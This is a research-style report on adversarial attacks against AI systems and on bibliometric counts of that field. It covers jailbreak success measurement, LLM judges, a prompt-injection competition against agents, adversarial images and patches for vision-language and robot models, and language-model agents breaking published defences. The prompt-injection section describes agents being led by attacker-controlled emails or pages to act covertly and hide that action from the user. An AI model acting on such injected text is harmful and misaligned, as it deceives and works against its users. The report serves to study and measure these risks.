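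Attackers can maximise an image classifier's loss, but without a definition of harm, no loss function measures it. Automated attacks on language models therefore maximise a rough stand-in. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than these algorithms do, whereas algorithms find stronger attacks than people do on image classifiers.

This also makes defense harder. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, needs a good approximation to the worst input at every step. Without that approximation, developers can train only against attacks that are already known. Randomized smoothing proves that a classifier's label stays the same within some distance of an input, but there is no agreed distance to certify for a jailbreak.

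An evaluation of a defence also has to measure how useful the model remains across an open-ended range of tasks, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Many of the leading models are private, and their developers update them without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system.

These complaints apply less to some attacks, such as prompt injection, where success can be quite clear because a program can check whether the model sent the email.

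### Who decides whether an attack worked

Checking thousands of free-form answers by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether each one is harmful. Early checks of this method looked good. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one in which three experts labelled 100 exchanges, with 95 percent agreement. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 88 percent of the time.

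Judges do much worse on the output of real attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open models, kept the responses that an automated judge had marked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper prints 78 percent for the harmful group, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) On average, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip.

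Judges can still be useful in general, because the sample left out the plain refusals, which make up most responses and on which judges and people usually agree. The errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that tries 10,000 times will produce about ten false successes on a single request, and one is enough to count as a break.

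Other judges err in the opposite direction, missing harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three language models as judges and found that, given the same 100 harmful answers, one would count 6 successful attacks and another 65. Changes that left the harmful content intact also reversed these judges' verdicts between 57 and 100 percent of the time.

A judge can therefore make an attack look much stronger or much weaker than it is, and a reader can't tell which from the success rate alone. Both papers recommend that researchers measure the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm, and correct the success rate for it. If a paper reports 80 percent success and the judge's precision is 50 percent, the corrected figure is 40 percent. This part of Rando and colleagues' argument has held up very well.

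### Is there really no progress?

One reply to the argument is that the problems are harder because researchers are finally working on real security. They could have invented a text equivalent of the L∞ budget, such as attacks limited to a few changed words, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real vulnerability is worthwhile even when "harm" is vaguely defined, but think that scientific understanding needs narrow problems with exact definitions. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* makes a similar case, and adds that academics should stop trying to find the best attack on private models and build shared leaderboards instead.

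The same dangerous information can take many forms, so it is hard to list everything a language model must never output, and harder still to check that it never will. This weakens another reply, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to recognise guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it.

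The most serious objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests, for the newer system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as ten minutes for the older system and seven hours for the newer one. The test concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

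AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Rando and colleagues had already suggested that developers may be reducing the average failure while barely improving the worst case. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the attacker's effort matters, which it usually does in practical security. By that measure, the word "any" in the title of Rando and colleagues' paper is too strong. Still, seven hours of one expert's time is a small obstacle for anyone who badly wants the answer. The gain is also uneven. Davies reports that biological misuse took five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took ten minutes.

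Published defences have a poorer record. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that adaptive attacks have easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0 percent, much as they did with image classifiers.

On CIFAR-10, researchers could track robust accuracy for years under one fixed test, but language models have no comparable record. AISI's comparison covers two unnamed systems, and its results depend on the skill of the people attacking them. It is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but other researchers can't repeat it.

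### Agents that read hostile text

A software agent is a language model that can take actions such as sending email, editing code or clicking on a web page. Prompt injection matters most for agents because a manipulated agent can take harmful actions as well as produce text.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 leading models. Each attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent messages, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

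In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid that action from the user. A total of 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they had only a single turn. Several of the companies whose models were tested helped design or sponsor the competition, although participants saw the models only under random names. The organisers plan regular new rounds with new scenarios because old attacks become outdated. This keeps the test current but makes rounds harder to compare.

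The half-percent rate is per attempt, and successes kept accumulating at a steady pace throughout the competition. VentureBeat reported figures for repeated attempts from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6 percent. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some of the test cases must be much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

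*AgentDyn* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that attack development now lags behind defence development, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern with images. Its standard attacks succeeded at most 5.0 percent of the time against three recent models, and attacks written by hand for each scenario succeeded 2.1 to 5.6 percent of the time.

But a low success rate can mean either a robust model or a weak attack, the same ambiguity that masked gradients created. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, language models played the attacker in 21 scenarios. They succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on their first message and 8.3 to 19.0 percent when they could adjust their approach over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of the weaknesses.

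### Pictures and robots

Vision-language models also take images, which are continuous input, unlike text. An attacker can again follow a gradient to change every pixel slightly, at least on a surrogate model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a test in which Google's Bard, an early commercial chatbot, described altered images wrongly 22 percent of the time.

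Later commercial models are not immune. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one altered image made Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and two other chatbots describe two giraffes in a zoo, as the attack intended. Earlier benchmarks would have suggested that such a targeted attack on private models was difficult. However, the example is a single chosen picture, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

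Open models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B succeeded more often as the perturbation budget grew, while the success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2 percent. The paper treats Phi as a promising design to study. But Athalye and colleagues listed a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget as a symptom of masked gradients, so researchers should try an adaptive attack on Phi first.

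Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a printed pattern, 18 centimetres square, in view of a real robot arm's camera. The attacker needs information from inside the model but sees only the beginning of the arm's movement, and cannot change the pattern after that. The attack places the pattern where the model attends most, then optimises it to draw attention away from the objects in the instruction and to push the arm off its smooth path.

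The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent when putting a bottle into a pot and from 58 to 8 percent when moving an object between two bowls, with 50 trials in each condition. The physical test compared only normal and attacked conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop an ordinary printed picture of the same size would have caused. In simulation, blurring or compressing the camera image hardly weakened the attack. A separate attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a textured ball three centimetres across and lowered the success rates of two other robot-control models by 31.2 to 39.9 percent on average over 13 tasks.

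Attacks on robots don't need a judge to decide whether they succeeded, because success is a visible physical outcome, such as whether a bottle ends up in a pot. In this respect they resemble image attacks, even though the system under attack includes a language model.

### Language models as attackers

Anyone can check an attack on an image classifier by counting wrong labels. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models can do the attacker's job. They gave an agent a defence against adversarial images to break, work that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues had done by hand.

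They wanted real defences, with the code that researchers had actually written. In the first version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues describe how they found them:

1. They collected nearly all of the 612,495 papers that researchers had uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple statistical classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples.
2. GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defence.
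3. They dropped papers without public code and chose 211 by hand that clearly proposed defences and differed from one another. Dozens of papers vary adversarial training in ways that make no difference to an attacker, for example, so they kept only a few.
4. They tried to run the code. Most of it still failed after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They got 46 papers to work, which gave 51 implementations because some papers had more than one.

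They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contains real defences rewritten to be as simple as possible. For each defence, the agent had to alter 1,000 images within a standard limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A defence counts as broken in the table if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the first version of the paper and the others from the published version.

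| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |

Performance on the exercises poorly predicted how well a model could break real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many real defences.

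The steps the agent had to take help explain the gap. It first had to run the defence as a function from an image to class probabilities, then make that function differentiable, then try the fast gradient sign method, and finally extend it to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, so half of its 40 failures came at the first step. Many defences processed the image in complicated code that the agent couldn't convert, and others contained operations with no useful gradient. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never found a fix.

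Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Excluding those 16 would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on real defences from 22 percent (11 of 51) to 31 percent (11 of 35), still well below its 54 percent on exercises. Much of the gap is therefore due to the difficulty of working with untidy research code rather than the robustness of the defences.

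Published attacks already existed for some of the defences, and a model might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving the agent the attack paper directly made no significant difference. They also warn against treating each successful attack as conclusive evidence against a defence, because some of the implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

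The scores are now old. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the published paper dates from July 2025. Carlini and colleagues noted that agents' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had risen from 4 to 55 percent in under a year. Since the project's agents failed mostly at programming, those of late 2026 could probably score far above 37 percent.

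## How large is the field, and who works in it?

Carlini, who helped break many of the defences described above, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. A reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to a list of more than 1,000 papers. When updates to the list ended in September 2025, it had 13,697, all from the preprint server arXiv. A continuation, announced in Waseda University's *New pages*, uses an automated classifier to find new papers every week. By 1 September 2026 it had found 2,806 more, for a total of about 16,500.

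Other counts give very different totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) credits China with 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024, or 27 percent of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles overall. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found 4,406 papers in the largest group they studied. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the Observatory.

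| Count | Where the papers come from | How papers qualify | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's list | arXiv | About adversarial examples | To September 2025 | 13,697 |
| Waseda University | arXiv | Resemble the papers on Carlini's list | September 2025 to August 2026 | 2,806 |
| ETO | English-language articles | About adversarial machine learning | 2019 to 2024 | About 33,000 |
| Toner and Acharya, main cluster | Six databases, including arXiv | Linked by citations | To 2021 | 4,406 |

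Most of the differences come from scope. A count based on arXiv leaves out journal and conference papers that were never posted there. Adversarial machine learning is also a broader subject than adversarial examples, and usually includes data poisoning and attacks that extract private training data. CSET's figure is small mainly because it is old and because a paper that applies adversarial examples to, say, malware may belong to a different citation group. For adversarial examples alone, 16,500 is the most useful figure, though it is a minimum.

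The newest part of that figure depends on a simple classifier that scores each paper by its words, much as early spam filters did. Waseda University lists every paper that scores at least 40 percent. In a test on papers not used in training, the classifier scored a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it 99.8 percent of the time. But arXiv now receives about 40,000 papers a month, so wrongly admitting even one in a thousand would add 40 false entries to a monthly list of about 240. Obvious errors in the August 2026 list include a paper on a game-theory contest called General Lotto and another on Spectre, a hardware flaw in computer processors.

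### How CSET found its clusters

A research cluster is a group of papers put together by their citation links. CSET's Map of Science sorts the scientific literature into such clusters, and Toner and Acharya searched it for three kinds of AI safety research: robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (having a model learn from people what its goal should be). The search had four steps:

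1. Take keywords from three overviews of AI safety. The robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "fail-safe".
2. Find the clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers used a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
3. Read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and discard those on other subjects, such as spelling correction or health records. This left 13.
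4. Read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, and discard any in which less than 40 percent of papers seemed relevant. This left eight, with 15,197 papers.

Three of the eight were about robustness. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about making adversarial examples and defending against them. Toner and Acharya judged 96 percent of it relevant, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. The second had 967 papers and covered adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors. The third had 781, mostly on testing and verifying machine-learning systems.

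Toner and Acharya conclude that adversarial examples dominate robustness research, and suggest that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems. But their method made the first finding likely. They left out the keyword "distributional shift", a common term for data that differ from the training data, because it is used so widely across machine learning, and this made work on natural robustness harder to find. Such work may also be scattered over many clusters, whereas papers on adversarial examples tend to cite the same few early papers, which holds their cluster together. The brief is good evidence that research on adversarial examples forms a large and coherent field, but weaker evidence of its size relative to other robustness research.

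The eight clusters together held about 0.8 percent of the more than 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mostly of AI papers, and the main adversarial cluster held about 0.2 percent. CSET used clusters again in its 2023 study of the keywords in these papers.

The three robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017, helped by the attacks, shared software and broken defences already described. AI research as a whole was also growing, but from a much larger base, so the field's share of AI papers must have risen in those years. The general growth of deep learning therefore can't fully explain the field's faster growth.

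### More papers, but a smaller share

The field's share of new papers now seems to be falling. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, which Boboris attributes partly to AI tools that make research faster. arXiv limited submissions per person from October 2026, but *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports about 42,000 new papers that month.

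The monthly counts from Waseda University show no comparable growth:

| Period | Papers on adversarial examples per month |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 to February 2026 | About 225 on average |
| March 2026 | 248 |
| April 2026 | 241 |
| May 2026 | 341 |
| June 2026 | 295 |
| July 2026 | 220 |
| August 2026 | 226 |

The counts for July and August 2026 are almost the same as the average for the previous autumn and winter. If arXiv's total grew at a steady rate, it rose by about a quarter over that time, so the field's share fell by about a fifth. The trend is harder to read because of the jump in May, which may be seasonal. Conference deadlines affect when researchers post their papers, but one year of data can't show whether they explain the jump.

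A longer comparison also suggests that the field's share of arXiv papers has fallen. Carlini's list grew by about 180 papers a month between November 2019 and September 2025. Interpolation between the totals that Boboris gives suggests that arXiv received very roughly 17,500 papers a month over that period, so the field's share was about 1 percent. Over the following year, the list's continuation added 244 papers a month while arXiv received perhaps 34,000, a share of about 0.7 percent.

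The fall could be partly an artefact, because the classifier learned from older papers and may miss new kinds of attack described in different words. For the true share to have stayed at 1 percent, the classifier would have to be missing about 100 relevant papers a month, which is possible. It would have to be missing even more for the share to have risen.

The field has probably shrunk more as a share of AI research than as a share of arXiv as a whole. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the two years when total arXiv submissions doubled. If the field had kept pace with that category, it would have grown from about 40 papers a month to today's 244, but Carlini's list was already growing by an average of about 180 a month. The sixfold figure may overstate the growth of AI research, since authors choose their own category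 and more of them may now choose this one.

arXiv received 2,980,812 submissions between 1991 and 12 March 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page. The two lists had about 15,000 papers by then, or about one in every 200 submissions.

### China, the United States and India

ETO counts an article for every country where at least one author's institution is based. An article by researchers in Beijing and Boston counts for both China and the United States, so the countries' shares overlap.

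| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Change from 2019 to 2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | +105% | 25.9 |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | +395% | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | +23% | 35.0 |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | +89% | 39.8 |
| South Korea | 930 | 3% | +64% | 25.5 |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% | 30.6 |
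| Canada | 867 | 3% | +42% | 26.7 |
| Japan | 710 | 2% | +12% | 20.7 |
| Singapore | 641 | 2% | +119% | 44.9 |

This reverses the order in CSET's earlier brief, in which American papers on robustness clearly outnumbered Chinese ones up to 2020. The two sources define the field differently and so cover different sets of papers, which may explain some of the reversal. But China's output doubled while US output shrank, and the simplest explanation is that China did overtake the United States. The Observatory counts only articles in English, so it may understate China's output.

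American articles receive many more citations on average, and Indian ones far fewer. Part of this gap comes from the age of the articles. A paper from 2019 has had five more years to collect citations than one from 2024, so rapid growth in output lowers a country's average. Age can't be the whole reason, because Singapore's output more than doubled and its articles have the highest average of the ten countries.

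The Observatory also gives figures for a smaller set of about 3,400 articles, apparently the most cited tenth. China leads there too, with 1,084 articles to 854 for the United States and 181 for India. About 12 percent of all Chinese articles are in this set, compared with 14 percent of American and 5 percent of Indian ones. But the American articles in the set average 226 citations and the Chinese ones 129, so the United States probably still produces more of the papers with the very highest citation counts.

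Universities and public research institutes publish most of the research. Nine of the ten most productive are in China, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545 articles and Tsinghua University with 384. The other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Among companies, Microsoft has 140 articles, Tencent 128, Alibaba 125 and IBM 120. The ten most productive companies together contributed to at most 836 articles, about 2.5 percent of the total. Companies probably do more research than they publish, since a company that protects its own model has little reason to describe how.

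### More attacks than defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and labelled each as an attack or a defence by its main contribution. After excluding surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant side, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

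The ratio of attacks to defences varies by publication venue. In security venues it was 2.10 to 1, and at USENIX Security, a leading conference, it was 3.50 to 1. AI venues as a whole were close to even, at 1.12 to 1. Four large general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) had more defences than attacks, while the three main computer vision conferences had between 4.6 and 17 attacks for every defence.

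Attack and defence papers appeared in similar numbers until about 2015. Attack papers then became more numerous, and the gap was widest in 2021. Both counts fall after 2022, which Zhang attributes to the delay before reviews cite new work rather than to a real decline.

The overall ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Suya and colleagues' review of black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. If a paper is counted once for each review that cites it, the ratio for all 16 reviews is 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the black-box review lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the certified robustness review instead raises it to 1.92. The black-box review may also explain much of the imbalance at the vision conferences, since it covers attacks on image classifiers.

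Most of the 16 reviews nevertheless cite more attacks than defences (12 according to the paper's appendix, 11 according to its text). But seven of the 16 concern privacy or the theft of models, so the count is weak evidence about adversarial examples in particular. Zhang also looked at further surveys, including three on adversarial examples that show no consistent lean. One cites 27 attacks and 45 defences, another 25 and 7, and the third 56 and 31.

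Zhang's explanation is that an attack needs to work only once to be publishable, while a defence must withstand many attacks without making the model less useful. This fits the history of broken defences, but it doesn't show that few researchers work on defence. Many of the defences that Carlini counted among conference submissions in 2020 presumably failed or were never published. Someone writing a review years later would have had little reason to cite them, so citations in reviews are a better measure of which work lasted than of what researchers tried.

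### What the papers attack now

The August 2026 titles on the Waseda University list give a rough picture of the field's current targets. The sorting in this table is this report's, not the university's, and is based only on the titles.

| Target system | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, agents and retrieval systems | 87 | 38% |
| Other vision models | 33 | 15% |
| Vision-language and speech-language models | 21 | 9% |
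| Malware, intrusion and fraud detectors | 15 | 7% |
| Image and video generators | 10 | 4% |
| Federated learning (training shared among many devices) | 9 | 4% |
| Models of graphs, such as social networks | 4 | 2% |
| Other | 6 | 3% |
| No target named in the title | 41 | 18% |
| Total | 226 | 100% |

Language models are now by far the most common target. Together with models that combine language with images or speech, they account for nearly half of the papers. About a dozen titles mention jailbreaks, and about as many mention prompt injection. Six concern vision-language-action models, which control robots. Many of the titles that name no target are about general methods such as adversarial training, which researchers usually test on images, so the table probably undercounts current work on vision.

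The result also depends heavily on the 40 percent cutoff. Of the 40 papers that scored 90 percent or more, only 3 concern language models and 14 concern vision models. Of the other 186, 84 concern language models and 19 concern vision models. The classifier was trained on a list of adversarial-example papers that goes back to the years when images were the usual target, so it gives lower scores to papers on jailbreaks or poisoned documents. A slightly higher cutoff would remove many of these papers, and a lower one would probably add more.

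Whether language models have taken over the field depends partly on what counts as an adversarial example. If jailbreaks count, language models have become the field's main subject, and the total of 16,500 papers is probably too low. If only small input changes that leave the correct answer the same are included, the field is smaller, and vision models are still its most common target.

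## What does the rise from 25 to 57 percent in keyword use measure?

In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) counted the papers that used a trustworthy-AI keyword, such as robustness, safety or privacy. In the main cluster of papers on adversarial attacks, the share rose from 25 percent around 2017 to 57 percent in 2021. This could mean that researchers became more concerned about whether people can trust AI, or that they gave their subject a new name.

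### How CSET chose the papers

Toney and Probasco, who worked at CSET, combined a keyword search with citation links:

1. They started with about 2.3 million papers from 2010 to 2021 that CSET's classifier had identified as AI research.
2. They searched the English titles and abstracts for 13 keywords: accountability, bias, explainability, fairness, interpretability, privacy, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and trust. At least one appeared in 322,209 papers, or 14 percent.
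3. They looked up these papers in the Map of Science, which has more than 120,000 research clusters.
4. They kept every cluster in which at least 25 percent of the papers had a keyword. There were 18.

Most of the keywords come from NIST's risk management framework. CSET added "trust" and left out two of NIST's terms, "valid" and "accurate", because they appear in AI papers on almost any subject, including predicting house prices.

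The rise from 25 to 57 percent is for cluster 2381 alone, the main one of the six clusters, out of 18, that concern attacks. It covers adversarial perturbations and black-box attacks, and 50 percent of its papers had a keyword. The other five cover backdoors and data poisoning (41 percent), attacks on text classifiers (40 percent), and three ways of deceiving face or iris recognition (25 to 28 percent).

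### Any of 13 words

The figure is the share of papers with at least one of the 13 keywords. Robustness was the most frequent keyword in the cluster, but fewer than 57 percent of papers used it unless every paper with a keyword did. If half the papers in a cluster have a keyword, the most frequent of the 13 could in theory appear in only about 4 percent of the cluster's papers. The real share is certainly higher, since robustness and security each appeared in at least 10 percent of papers across the six attack clusters.

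The study doesn't show how much of the rise came from robustness and how much from security, safety or the other keywords. One appendix charts the yearly share of papers with at least one keyword, and another breaks the shares down by keyword, but neither follows a single keyword over time.

A keyword match is also weak evidence of a paper's subject. Toney and Probasco list the ten papers that the 18 clusters cited most, with the keywords each contains. Five are from cluster 2381. The 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples" counts only because it matches "interpretable", probably through the word "uninterpretable" in its abstract. An early paper on federated learning (training shared among many devices) matches on "robust" as well as "privacy".

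The study picks out two other clusters that grew quickly while their keyword share rose:

| Cluster | Most frequent keyword | Share around 2017 | Share in 2021 | Rise | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Robustness | 25% | 57% | 32 points | 50% |
| Federated learning | Privacy | 24% | 45% | 21 points | 33% |
| Explainable AI | Interpretability | 42% | 63% | 21 points | 52% |

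Keyword use in papers on adversarial attacks started at nearly twice the average for AI papers and rose the most of the three clusters. But Toney and Probasco singled out these clusters partly because their shares had risen, so the table can't show what happened in a typical cluster.

### What researchers mean by the words

A month earlier, in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) had examined how researchers use each keyword by reading the titles and abstracts of the 50 most-cited AI papers from 2021 that contained it.

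| Keyword | How the 50 papers used it | Clusters with at least one AI paper using it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half about the reliability of AI, about a third about using AI to make something else reliable | 15,103 |
| Safety | About half about the safety of AI, half about using AI to make something else safer | 9,120 |
| Robustness | Mostly about AI, often as a measure for comparing methods | 8,758 |
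| Bias | Nearly two thirds in a technical sense, the rest about racial or gender bias | 7,334 |
| Security | About half about using AI for security, eight in passing (such as "food security"), the rest about the security of AI | 6,882 |
| Privacy | Nearly all about protecting the data of users or devices | 2,620 |

The term "robustness" had a fairly consistent meaning, but many papers used it to report that a new method was more robust than an older one, much as they might report that it was faster. A paper can do this without being about trustworthy AI. The finding applies less directly to cluster 2381, where robustness usually means resistance to attack and is often the main subject.

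Toney and Probasco regard the spread of robustness over 8,758 clusters as further evidence that it is a general measure rather than a separate research area. That is about 5 percent of the 166,000 clusters they searched, and one paper was enough for a cluster to count. The number also depends heavily on how common a word is. According to *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), 14,812 papers used reliability in 2021 and only 276 used accountability, which still appears in 608 clusters. Relative to its use that year, accountability is the more widely scattered of the two, but it is not a routine measure of performance. The 50 papers on robustness are better evidence than the cluster count.

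### A new name for the field

Researchers on adversarial examples increasingly called their subject "adversarial robustness", which adds a keyword to an abstract even if the work is the same. They could describe a defense against adversarial examples as a way to improve a network's adversarial robustness. The titles of some well-known papers fit this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues' title from 2014 has none of the keywords, while Croce and Hein's from 2020 has both "reliable" and "robustness". But Carlini and Wagner had already put "robustness" in a title in 2016, and a few well-known titles can't show how quickly the word spread.

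AAAI, a large AI conference, requires each submission to carry one of its official keywords. Probasco and colleagues found that the 2019 list included only two of the 13 trustworthy-AI terms, explainability and security. AAAI added robustness in 2020 and safety in 2021. The rise began around 2017, so these additions can't have started it, but they may have strengthened it by giving authors a reason to present their work as robustness research.

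The explainable AI cluster gives a rough idea of how high the share can go when a field's name contains a keyword. Its share reached only 63 percent because many papers in such a field don't use the field's name in their title or abstract. The adversarial cluster had come close to that level, at 57 percent.

### More papers on defence

A change in the kinds of papers could also have raised the total. Suppose that 80 percent of defence papers and 20 percent of attack papers use a keyword. (These numbers are invented.) If defences make up 10 percent of all papers, the overall share is

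0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 percent.

If defences grow to 60 percent of papers, it becomes

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 percent.

This would reproduce nearly the whole rise without either group changing how it writes.

The real mix of papers probably didn't change that much. Akhtar and colleagues found more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at six leading venues over about three years to 2021. Defence was the main subject of around 74 percent at machine-learning venues and 40 percent at computer vision venues. Since the two groups of venues published these papers at almost the same rate, about 57 percent of all the papers were mainly about defence. The starting share is less certain, but most of the reviews that Zhang examined cite more attacks than defences. If defences rose from 45 percent of papers, close to their share in Zhang's whole sample, to 57 percent, total keyword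 use would rise by only about 7 percentage points at the invented rates.

The explanation doesn't work with other rates either. Even if every defence paper used a keyword and no attack paper did, defences would have to gain 32 points, from 45 to 77 percent of all papers, to account for the whole rise. That is more than Akhtar and colleagues found even at the machine-learning venues. The actual difference in keyword use between the two groups is also likely to be smaller than in the example, because attack papers often describe their methods as tests of robustness. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both on CSET's list of most-cited papers, match on a form of "robust".

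This argument depends on two samples that don't match cluster 2381. Zhang counted papers cited in reviews, including many about privacy, so defences may have made up less than 45 percent of the cluster in 2017. An increase in defence papers could therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

### Small numbers in the early years

A percentage from a year with few papers can be far from the underlying rate. If two of a cluster's eight first-year papers used a keyword, the share would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 65 percent. The interval would narrow to 9 to 49 percent with 5 out of 20 papers, and to about 19 to 32 percent with 50 out of 200.

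Cluster 2381 began to grow quickly only around 2017, so the shares from its first years mean little. By 2017 it probably had enough papers that chance alone is unlikely to explain a 32-point rise. Chance may still have exaggerated the rise, because choosing the clusters with the largest rises favours those whose shares happened to start low.

The early papers may also have covered different topics. Citation links determine a paper's cluster, so the cluster can include older work on related problems, written before the field had a settled vocabulary. If abstracts became longer between 2017 and 2021, the chance of finding at least one of the 13 words would have risen in every cluster.

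### More concern about trust

Two findings support the idea that researchers did become more concerned about trustworthy AI. Probasco and colleagues report that the number of papers with a keyword grew faster than the number of AI papers in general from 2016 onwards. The keyword share also rose in three clusters that study different problems and favour different keywords. A new name for adversarial research can't explain why papers on federated learning mentioned privacy more often.

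However, each field could have had its own reason. Federated learning is promoted mainly as a way to protect privacy, and "explainable AI" became the established name of a research area. The trend across all of AI was also much smaller in absolute terms. The keyword share for all AI papers averaged 14 percent over twelve years, which left little room for a steady rise of anything like 32 points.

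Government policy is a poor explanation for the start of the rise. The latest papers date from 2021, so NIST's framework can't have influenced them. The draft that CSET cites came out in August 2022 and the final version in January 2023. The papers may have influenced the framework, since NIST consulted academics and companies for several years while writing it.

Policies issued early enough to have influenced researchers emphasised different words. Toney-Wails and colleagues read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, several of them first issued in 2019 or 2020. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Robustness, the leading keyword in the adversarial cluster, was not among them. If researchers had taken their vocabulary from governments, more of them would probably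 have written about accountability, which was prominent in the policy documents but the rarest of the 13 terms in research.

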